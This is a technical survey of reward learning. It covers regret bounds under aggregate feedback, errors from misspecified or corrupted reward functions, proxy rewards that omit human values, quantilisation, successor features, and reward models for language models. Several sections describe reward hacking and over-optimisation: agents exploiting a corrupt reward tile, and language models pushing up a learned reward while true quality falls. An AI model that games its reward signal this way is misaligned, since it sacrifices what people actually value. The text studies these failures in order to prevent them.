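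A learner may not need to divide the total among the steps. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) compares actions in a given state at a given step by averaging the totals of all episodes in which the agent took each action there. These totals include what happened earlier, but under a fixed policy the earlier part doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels. An adversary may change the losses in every episode. With known transitions, the regret is of order H²√(SAK), which is optimal and a factor of H above the best possible result with per-step feedback. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) adds an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically if the losses turn out to come from a fixed distribution.

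All of these regret bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for very large problems. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) returns to general features and assumes that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features, with separate reward weights for each step. Least squares on the totals estimates all dH weights together, and the regret is of order √(d⁵H⁷K), regardless of the number of states. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with regret proportional to √K even when the loss weights change from episode to episode. In that case there is no single reward function to recover, and regret is measured against the best fixed policy.

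These results depend on the score being a sum. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learner can also learn from a single good-or-bad label per episode, if the labels follow a suitable parametric model. But such labels become uninformative when trajectories are long. In Du and colleagues' version, the probability of a "good" label is a logistic function of the total reward, which is nearly flat when the total is far from zero, so almost every label is then the same. The regret grows exponentially with the length of a segment, so more frequent labels help a great deal, unlike more frequent totals.

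Learning is harder if the label records whether *every* step succeeded. An agent that acts at random almost always fails somewhere, and the label does not show where. Ren and Xie prove that with H steps, a learner may need more than 2^(H−2) trajectories (about 262,000 for 20 steps) to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar difficulty with only two steps, when each reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. The required number of episodes grows like d² if the learner sees a reward for each step, but can grow exponentially in d if it sees only the total.

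## Acting on an incomplete reward function, 2014 to 2025

Most of the learners in the last section had features that could express the true reward. If the designer leaves out a feature or the trainer gives biased scores, the learned weights will be wrong however much data the designer collects. How much harm this does depends on how the agent uses the weights. An agent that maximises the learned reward seeks out the situations where that reward is highest, and in some of these it may be higher than the true reward.

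### From reward error to lost value

Let r̂ be the learned reward function, and suppose that it is within ε of the true one, r, in every state and for every action. Along any trajectory, the discounted errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so the learned value of any policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true value V. Let π\* be the best policy for the true rewards and π̂ the best for the learned ones. The learned rewards may overrate π̂ by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate π\* by the same amount, but π̂ scores at least as high as π\* under them. Therefore

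V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

From four noisy trips, the delivery robot estimated weights of (2.07, −1.07) instead of the true (2, −1). Over trips with up to two parcels and three carpets, the largest error in its estimated reward is 0.2, for a trip with no parcels and three carpets. With γ = 0.9, the robot loses at most 4 in total discounted reward by acting on these weights. This bound is useful because delivering two parcels on every trip without crossing a carpet would earn 40.

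The bound depends on the largest error in the learned reward, but regression controls only an average error. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 routes, each worth 1 except for one that leads through wet paint and is worth −5. The learned reward is exact for the other 999 routes but gives the wet-paint route +5. The average absolute error is only 0.01, and a test on randomly chosen routes would probably miss the problem. But the robot takes the wet-paint route every time and loses 6 on each trip compared with any other route. The coefficients C₁ and C₂ in El Asri and colleagues' theorem account for this by measuring how much more often a policy visits some states than they appear in the data. In this example, the robot takes the wet-paint route 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data.

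Errors that average zero also make the option with the highest estimate look better than it is. If the 1,000 routes were equally good and their estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate would be about 0.65 too high on average. The robot would lose nothing by choosing that route, because the others are no better. If the routes differed, it would lose reward whenever the errors gave a worse route the highest estimate.

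### How the error grows with the number of features

A small misfit can also become a large error when the learner extrapolates. Suppose some pair of weights predicts the true reward of every trip to within ε, and the robot measures only two trips, without noise: one with a single parcel and one with a single carpet. Each fitted weight can then be off by up to ε. The predicted reward for carrying one parcel across three carpets can be off by up to 5ε, with 4ε from the weights and ε from that trip's own misfit.

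Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out how large this effect can be when the learner chooses what to measure. Their learner has k actions, each with d known features, and rewards within ε of some linear function. If it measures about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions without noise, a weighted least-squares fit predicts the reward of every action to within

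ε(1 + √(2d)),

however large k is. Taking the action with the highest prediction costs at most twice that. With 64 features, the learner needs about 380 measurements, its largest error is at most 12.3ε, and its loss is at most 24.6ε.

The square root comes from leverage. Let ρ(a) be the share of the weight that the fit gives to action a, let G = Σρ(a)aaᵀ, and let Δₐ be the misfit at a. The misfits change the prediction for action b by

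Σ ρ(a)Δₐ bᵀG⁻¹a, which is at most ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b).

The quantity under the root is b's leverage multiplied by the number of observations. Its average over the measured actions is always d, so no choice of measurements can bring its maximum below d. Lattimore and colleagues use measurements that keep the maximum below 2d.

Getting the error much closer to ε can take an extremely large number of trials. Suppose one of a million actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With 1,769 features, every action can have a feature vector of length 1 such that the inner product of any two different vectors is between −0.25 and 0.25. Using the valuable action's feature vector as the weights then predicts 1 for that action and between −0.25 and 0.25 for every other. So whichever action is the valuable one, some linear model is within ε = 0.25 of every reward, but a learner still has to try about 500,000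 actions on average to find it. In general, with d features, the number of trials needed to come within δ of the best action can grow like exp(d(ε/δ)²/8). These are worst cases, and many sets of features require far fewer trials.

In ordinary prediction, where the learner draws actions at random and we test it on further random draws, the misfit adds only a term of order ε² to the mean squared error, with no factor of √d. The same least-squares fit can therefore predict rewards well on held-out data but much less accurately at the action an optimiser picks.

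With noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly measures the remaining actions and discards those that look clearly worse than the best. Its total loss over n choices is of order

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the reward lost while learning, which falls towards zero per choice. The second is the reward lost to misspecification, which stays at about ε√d per choice, up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that the usual optimistic algorithm, which relies on a confidence ellipsoid around its estimated weights, can fail when the available actions change from round to round. Their correction requires knowing ε.

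In sequential problems, the loss is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² when the features can approximate the action values of every policy to within ε. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that accumulate as the learner repeatedly improves its policy, and the other from acting on the final action values. With γ = 0.9, the two factors together multiply ε√d by 100.

### When the reward omits something people value

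These results assume that the misfit is small everywhere. Leaving out a feature can make the misfit large, and maximising the fitted reward can make it grow. Suppose the robot delivers the nearest parcel first, so the first parcel takes it across one carpet, the second across two, and so on. Its designer leaves out the carpet feature and fits a single parcel weight to the noiseless totals for mornings with one, two and three parcels.

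| Parcels delivered | Carpets crossed | True total reward | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 10 | −2 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 55 | −35 | 2.14 |

The parcel weight, 0.21, includes part of the carpet damage, as the formula for omitted-feature bias predicts. The weight is still positive, so the robot delivers as many parcels as it can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this happens under broad conditions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot receives a *proxy*, a reward that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

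If the robot's changes settle at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The lowest value may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is a disaster. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the achievable states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Then for any proxy and any u, however low, the robot eventually pushes utility below u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is some proxy for which this guarantee does not hold.

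The condition requires trade-offs that get worse. If every parcel required exactly one carpet crossing, a robot that counted only parcels would gain 1 per parcel indefinitely. When the reward is linear, the constraint has to make the trade-offs worse, as in the table, where each parcel requires more carpet crossings than the last. The limit on the omitted attribute also matters, because in a building with little carpet the loss would soon stop growing.

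Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. As it shifts resources evenly towards the first two attributes, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would not know when to stop.

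One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. But the designer would have to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which rarely cover every eventuality and which the parties sometimes plan to renegotiate as they learn more. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revision alone does not guarantee that utility increases, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. They therefore assume that the robot wastes no resources. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of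 resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, small changes by the robot increase utility. The person has to update the proxy before the robot has moved too far, and can keep updating it until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal.

The strongest result comes from combining the remedies. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant, the process converges to the best achievable state, provided that utility is concave and the constraint is convex. A person must also always know which attributes currently matter most and least, which is much of the information that reward learning is meant to recover.

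One simple way to revise the reward function is to refit its weights to new scores. If the manager also scores the morning with four parcels, the fitted parcel weight becomes −0.17, and the robot stops delivering altogether, although one or two parcels would have been best. Refitting prevents the excess deliveries but doesn't add the missing feature to the reward function.

### Corrupted rewards

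Refitting does not help if the new scores are wrong in the same way. As the first section explained, Everitt and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the errors, no amount of reward data can distinguish a world from its mirror image. They reject the natural assumption that each reading is within ε of the true reward, which would make the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound available, because it fails in all of their examples. In the household robot's shower, for instance, the reading is at its maximum and the true reward may be zero.

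They assume instead that at most q states give corrupt readings, and perhaps that the designer has made some states safe. These assumptions still don't guarantee good performance, even if the agent can reach and stay in any state and many states have high true rewards. When two or more states may be corrupt, an ordinary agent that maximises its readings and a Bayesian agent that treats them only as evidence about the true reward can both fall short of an informed agent by 1 − 1/m per step, where m is the number of unsafe states and the largest possible reward is 1. With 100 unsafe states, the shortfall can be 0.99. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles on the one whose reading best indicates a high reward. But the agent would get the same readings in a world where that state is corrupt and has almost no true reward, so it can't tell which world it is in.

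Extra information about a state's reward helps when it comes from a different state. The household robot learns about the shower's reward only while its sensor is wet. If it could ask a person in the kitchen about the shower, the faulty sensor would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that the agent can learn the whole reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be wrong, so the majority is right.

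Ordinary reinforcement learning never meets this condition when corruption is possible, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. Careful human evaluations made back in the laboratory can meet it. Stories that describe the value of situations can too, because the agent can hear them in many places. Watching a person act is a borderline case, since actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

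The theorem assumes that the error depends on where the agent receives the report. A trainer who adds 0.5 to the score for each parcel does so in both the kitchen and the corridor, so a majority vote among that trainer's reports would select the biased score. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

When no second source is available, they propose *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses at random among all states with readings above a threshold instead of going to the highest one. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably land on a good one. With at most q corrupt states out of N, and under the same favourable assumptions as before, a threshold of 1 − √(q/N) limits the shortfall per step to

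1 − (1 − √(q/N))²,

which is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt.

They tested this in a grid with one corrupt tile, which gave a reading of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and ordinary tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns action values from the readings.

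| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's average reading was about 0.92 in each case, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better with several goals, but their results varied greatly from run to run because each run ends on one randomly chosen tile. With one goal, the three thresholds gave different results even though they all select the same two tiles, and an even choice between those tiles would give 0.45 on average. The differences probably come from details of the implementation.

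### Is the linear form to blame?

The problems so far have come from missing features and wrong scores, and arguably not from the linear form itself. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) calls the linear form "not restrictive" because the features can be anything. If one of the features is the reward itself, a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others reproduces the reward exactly. But this does not help a designer who has to choose the features before knowing the reward.

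Barreto and colleagues had a good reason to want a linear reward. They study an agent that faces a series of tasks in the same environment, with the same features but different weights. For each policy π that it learns, the agent stores the *successor features*

ψ(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗφₜ],

which are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations (expected discounted feature totals), kept separately for each starting state s and first action a. The policy's action value in any task is then ψ(s, a)ᵀw. When a new task arrives, the agent estimates w by regressing observed rewards on features, and a multiplication gives the value of every old policy in the new task.

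Suppose the delivery robot has stored two policies. The direct one accumulates 5 parcels and 3 carpets, and the careful one 3 parcels and half a carpet. With weights of (2, −1) they are worth 7 and 5.5. If the building then lays expensive new carpets and the weights become (2, −3), they are worth 1 and 4.5, and the robot can switch without any further practice. Barreto and colleagues' agent can also combine policies, by taking in each state the action with the highest value under any of them. When the stored values are exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy. Its loss against the best policy for weights w is at most

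2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where the wⱼ are the weights of earlier tasks, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and ε is the error in the stored action values. The first term is the bound from the start of this section again, because two tasks with weights w and wⱼ differ in reward by at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, tested what happens when the features are fixed and the reward is not linear in them. The bound then has an additional term, the largest difference between the true reward and the nearest linear one. In their main experiment, an agent faced 300 tasks in sequence, moving through four rooms and collecting objects, each an orange or blue box or triangle. Its features recorded colour, shape and whether the agent had reached the goal. In the nonlinear tasks, each kind of object had its own random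 reward, so an orange box could be valuable even if orange triangles and blue boxes were not. A weighted sum of colours and shapes can match the rewards of any three of the four kinds of object, but this fixes its prediction for the fourth.

They compared successor features with their own method, which stores how often each combination of features will occur and can therefore evaluate any reward function of the features. When the best linear model of the reward had a mean error of 0.125, the two methods performed about equally. At a mean error of 1.625, successor features earned less than half as much reward as the other method. In a second experiment, a simulated car earned reward for staying at preferred distances from three markers. A linear reward function can only favour being nearer to a marker or farther from it, and successor features did worse than ordinary Q-learning on this task.

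The new method also did better over the 300 tasks when the rewards were linear, so linearity does not explain the whole gap. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda suggest that the new method's values are easier for the agent to approximate. They also show that with discrete features, their method is equivalent to a linear reward with one indicator for each combination of feature values. Barreto and colleagues' claim therefore holds if the designer can still expand the features, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. When the agents had to learn four features from the first 20 tasks, the two methods performed about equally, and much worse than the new method did with the correct features.

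### More flexible models

A *Gaussian process* avoids choosing a fixed list of features. Instead of a weighted sum, the designer specifies a function k(x, x′), the *kernel*, which states how strongly the rewards of situations x and x′ should vary together. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the observed situations, and let k be the vector of values between them and a new situation x. The prediction for x and its variance are

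kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r and k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

The kernel τ²φᵀφ′ gives ridge regression again. With a kernel that decreases with distance, the model can fit curves and interactions, and its predictions become less certain away from the data.

In the earlier example with two doors, the data never include both doors open. A linear fit predicts a reward of 2 for that case, but the true reward is 0. A Gaussian process with the common kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) and noiseless data predicts 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.63. A robot that maximised either prediction would open both doors. A cautious robot that subtracted one standard deviation from the Gaussian process prediction would value that case at 0.58 and leave only one door open, for a known reward of 1.

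In 2014 Christian Daniel and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn a reward function for robotic grasping from an expert's ratings. The expert rated only the attempts that the system predicted would be most useful to rate. The model still needs the right inputs, because no kernel can recover the value of vases if the description of a trip doesn't mention them.

Neural networks can learn the reward from the raw state. Mehta and Losey also let the designer add any known features to the network's inputs, so a linear reward remains a special case. The drawback of this flexibility is that many functions fit the same data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) reports that reward models that worked for the agent trained alongside them can fail when researchers reuse them to train a new agent from scratch. One would expect this if the models fit well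 mainly in the states the first agent visited.

### Noticing and teaching a missing feature

Someone has to notice that a feature is missing before adding it. Bayesian learning does not detect a missing feature by itself, because it only compares weight vectors with one another. If all of them explain the data badly, the least bad one still gets most of the probability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should also estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person did, and learn less from input that none of them explains well. The paper demonstrates this on a seven-joint robot arm, using demonstrations and physical corrections.

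Regression allows a similar adjustment through the noise variance. Suppose the delivery robot believes that its weights are (2, −1), with a prior variance of 1 for each, and then makes its four usual trips and breaks a vase worth −5 on the last. If it assumes the usual noise variance of 0.0433, its weights move to (0.36, −1.02). But the residuals of a least-squares fit to these trips imply a variance of about 4.2, nearly a hundred times as large. With that variance, the weights move only to (1.11, −1.33). The error in the parcel weight is about half as large, although the carpet weight is now less accurate. Assuming more noise limits how much the broken vase changes the weights, but the robot still doesn't learn that vases matter.

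In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) have the person teach the missing feature directly. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup and the person wants it to stay away from a laptop. The person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe. This movement is a *feature trace*. Bobu and colleagues use traces rather than fitting the feature to numerical ratings by regression, because regression would take too many ratings and people are unreliable at giving precise ones. The method assumes that the feature starts at its highest value and decreases along the trace, so every pair of positions provides a comparison, and a trace with 50 positions gives 1,225 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it from demonstrations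 or corrections.

In experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. When the robot already knew some features, teaching it the missing one gave a reward function that generalised better than a network trained on the raw state. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method usually did better, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices. The novices had to teach a simulated arm online because of the pandemic, which made their input less accurate.

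Comparisons determine the order of a feature's values but not their spacing. For example, a distance and its cube rank all positions identically, but a reward that is linear in one is not linear in the other. The spacing of the learned feature's values therefore depends partly on the network and how it was trained, and the weight the robot later learns for the feature depends on that spacing.

### Choosing features for unknown tasks

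Sometimes the designer has to choose the features before anyone has specified a task. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asks which features lead to the best behaviour on average when the agent later fits the task's reward to them by least squares. Ollivier considers three kinds of random task: an independent random reward in every state, a single random goal, and a few rewards of random size scattered over random states. The same features are best for all three.

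Minimising the error in the reward is not the right aim. Ollivier's agent pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which also generated the data. If the penalty coefficient T is large, the loss from an imperfect fit is approximately

E[(Â − A)²]/(2T(1 − γ)),

where A is the advantage of an action under the reference policy and  is its estimate. The average is over the reference policy's own data. An average error is enough here because the penalty keeps the agent close to the situations that the data cover, so it cannot go far in search of places where the fit is too high.

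The best features are therefore the reward functions with the largest advantages for their size. The weather may strongly affect the manager's mood and scores, but the robot can't change it, so a weather feature would not help it choose between actions. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the reference policy, then I + γP + γ²P² + … adds up the policy's discounted future visits to each state. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix formed by adding this sum to its counterpart for time running backwards. These features vary slowly across the environment and capture long-range differences in reward. With γ close to 0, short-range differences matter most.

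Ollivier suggests that this explains why two existing ways of choosing features did well in earlier experiments, since both come close to the optimum. The paper is purely theoretical and gives no algorithm for learning the best features. Its results are approximations for a strong penalty, and it is not clear how well they hold for an agent freer to depart from the reference policy.

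## Ratings and language-model reward models, 2023 to 2026

A language model can supply the features, so nobody has to choose them. It is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its last hidden layer represents the text so far as a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. Developers turn it into a *reward model* by replacing its prediction layer with one that outputs a score. The reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) use a linear layer, applied to the hidden vector at the end of the response. For a prompt x and a response y, the score is wᵀφ(x, y), where φ is the hidden vector and w holds the layer's weights. Developers then train another language model to write responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

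### Frozen and trained features

If people rate responses on a numerical scale, and the developer freezes the network and fits only w by squared error, the model is again linear Gaussian and the classical results apply. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses frozen vectors of 4,096 numbers. Recursive least squares on vectors of this size would need a matrix of 17 million entries, which fits easily in memory. The amount of data is a tighter limit than memory. With 20,000 ratings, or about five per weight, the squared error would be about 20% above the best achievable by Widrow and Hoff's formula.

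The guarantees also require that the features do not depend on the noise in the ratings. If the developer first tuned the network on the same ratings, φ has already adapted to that noise. The estimated weights may then be biased, and the usual standard errors are too small.

When the developer trains the whole network, squared error is still maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise, because that step of the derivation did not use linearity. With θ for the network's other parameters and δ = r − wᵀφ for the prediction error, the online update becomes

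w ← w + αδφ and θ ← θ + αδ∇_θ(wᵀφ).

The answer no longer has a formula, and the search can end at different solutions. The individual weights also lose their meaning, because for any invertible matrix R, the features Rφ with the weights (R⁻¹)ᵀw give the same scores as φ with w. If the network can produce both sets of features, even unlimited data cannot identify w, although the data may still identify the reward function.

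### Ratings and pairwise choices

Most reward models learn from choices rather than ratings. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, assumes that the annotator picks y over y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)), where F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If the reward is linear, the probability is F(wᵀ(φ − φ′)), so fitting the weights is logistic regression on feature differences. A constant c added to every reward cancels:

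(r(y) + c) − (r(y′) + c) = r(y) − r(y′).

When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the constant in the reward cancels, and so does any term that depends only on the prompt. With ratings, least squares sets the constant to the average rating minus the average of wᵀφ. This value includes the rater's own offset, as it did for the robot's trainer.

For the delivery robot, a trip with one parcel and no carpet has a reward of 2, and a trip with one parcel and a carpet has a reward of 1. The manager would choose the first with probability F(1) = 0.73. That probability would be the same if the rewards were −8 and −9, because the difference is still 1. The robot therefore can't learn from the manager's choices whether either trip is better than staying put, unless staying put is one of the options.

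Choices also determine the size of the weights only relative to the noise in the annotator's judgements. If that noise doubles, the probability of choosing y over y′ becomes F((r(y) − r(y′))/2), and the fitted weights halve. A careless annotator with strong preferences can therefore have the same choice probabilities as a careful one with weak preferences.

The online update has a familiar form. If p is the predicted probability of the choice the annotator actually made, then

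w ← w + α(1 − p)(φ_chosen − φ_rejected).

If both weights start at zero and α = 0.25, the manager's choice of the trip without a carpet changes the weights to (0, −0.125). The parcel weight stays at zero because both trips had one parcel.

| Property | Frozen network, ratings | Frozen network, choices | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best set of weights | Yes, if no feature is a weighted sum of the others | Yes, if the same holds for feature differences and no weights rank every pair correctly | No |
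| Formula for the weights | Yes | No, but the search has no false minima | No |
| Unbiased weights | Yes, if the reward is linear and errors average zero | Only approximately, with many choices | Weights not identifiable |
| Exact update for each new observation | Recursive least squares | No | No |
| Constant offset | Recovered | Lost | Recovered from ratings, lost with choices |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why a reward model for choices needs features. Bradley–Terry scores also rank chatbots on public leaderboards. One leaderboard had 130 chatbots and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N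 log N comparisons. Features avoid this problem because all responses share the same weights.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on choices can recover reward differences if the true reward function is smooth enough. Their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a given response wins, so the bound is large when one response is almost certain to win. They conclude that annotators should compare responses of similar quality. A calculation with the Bradley–Terry model supports this. In that model, a choice reveals only the sign of the noisy difference in quality between two responses. If the responses are equally good, the choice carries 75% of the information that the noisy difference itself would provide. If they differ by 5 units, it carries only 2%.

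Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough. This is right when someone generates several responses and keeps the best, but it can fail when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose one route is always worth 1, and another is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. If a transformation keeps 0 and 1 but turns 3 into 1.5, the second route's average falls to 0.75 and the robot picks the wrong route.

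### A matched comparison of the two losses

Comparing ratings with choices fairly requires both kinds of judgement on the same responses. Wang and colleagues added choices to HelpSteer2, an existing dataset of ratings. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. They also chose the better of two responses and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

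These judgements were noisy. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped pairs on which even these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement to 0.878, partly because they had removed the disagreements.

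Across pairs, the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is evidently too coarse to record some differences that people can see.

All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and ended in a linear layer. Wang and colleagues tried three losses for choices. With Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m = 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of preference, these were

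−log F(Δ), −log F(Δ − m) and −m log F(Δ).

The second requires a larger gap for a stronger preference. The third treats a strong preference as if the annotator had made the same choice several times. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the helpfulness regression |
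|---|---|---|
| Squared error on all five attributes | 92.4 | |
| Squared error on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Choices, strength as a required gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Choices, strength as a multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on choices differ by 0.3 points. The standard error of such a score is roughly half a point, so the two are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations. They also infer that the two kinds of data complement each other, because a model trained on ratings and then on choices scored 93.7. The evidence for this is weaker, since two of the three choice losses did not improve on the regression model they started from.

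Moving the last model's parameters further in the direction of the second stage of training raised the score to 94.1, the highest among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. Developers have since used far more data. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the Skywork-Reward-V2 models of 2025 learned from about 26 million pairs.

The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The final choice-trained model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Because of the missing constant, these scores are meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

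The benchmark also shows that the "correct" reward depends on who supplies the labels. In its hardest category, the model that scored 94.1 was 5.7 points behind Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points apart on those labelled by the language model GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences, since its training data included GPT-4's judgements.

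### Training both losses together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both losses at the same time. Their network has one linear head with weights w_S for choices and another with a matrix of weights W_M for ratings of several attributes. Both heads read the same features, and training minimises

E[−log F(w_Sᵀ(φ_chosen − φ_rejected))] + E[‖W_Mᵀφ − r‖²],

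where r is the vector of ratings. The choices and ratings can come from different prompts and responses, which helps because choices are much easier to collect.

Joint training of a 2-billion-parameter network on 40,000 choices and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the choice head's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0 and the rating heads' average from 55.8 to 65.4. With a 7-billion-parameter network, the rating heads improved from 66.0 to 79.9. These gains come partly from extra data, since each jointly trained head benefits from a second dataset that its single-loss counterpart never used. Zhang and colleagues also prove that joint training lowers the error of both heads when there is enough data, but the proof assumes that one set of features is right for both. That assumption may not hold if people apply different standards when they rate and when they choose.

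Joint training also made the reward model harder to exploit. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model that had learned only from choices, quality rose slowly and then fell while the reward kept rising, which is the over-optimisation described in the previous section. With the jointly trained reward model, quality rose throughout. However, they measured quality with a larger reward model, not human judgement.

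An earlier design, ArmoRM, combines the two kinds of data in stages. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ArmoRM first learns to predict ratings of several attributes. That model is then frozen, and a small network trained on choices sets each attribute's weight. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4 with 20,000 rated examples instead of about 585,000.

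### Are ratings numbers?

Squared error treats the difference between "bad" and "okay" as equal to that between "okay" and "good", but ratings give only an order, so the two differences may not be equal. Ratings also cannot go past the ends of the scale, and one person's 4 may be another's 3.

Suppose that the delivery robot's manager rates a trip 0 if its reward is negative, 1 if it is between 0 and 1.5, and 2 if it is higher. The four usual trips, with noiseless rewards of 2, −1, 1 and 3, receive ratings of 2, 0, 1 and 2. Least squares with an intercept gives

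rating = 1 + φ₁ − φ₂,

which fits all four ratings exactly. But a parcel now appears to be worth one carpet instead of two. The top of the scale hid the difference between trips 1 and 4, and the perfect fit gives no warning. If the designer codes the top class as 3 instead of 2, the weights become (1.5, −1.67), and a parcel is worth only 0.9 carpets. The manager's opinions are the same in both cases.

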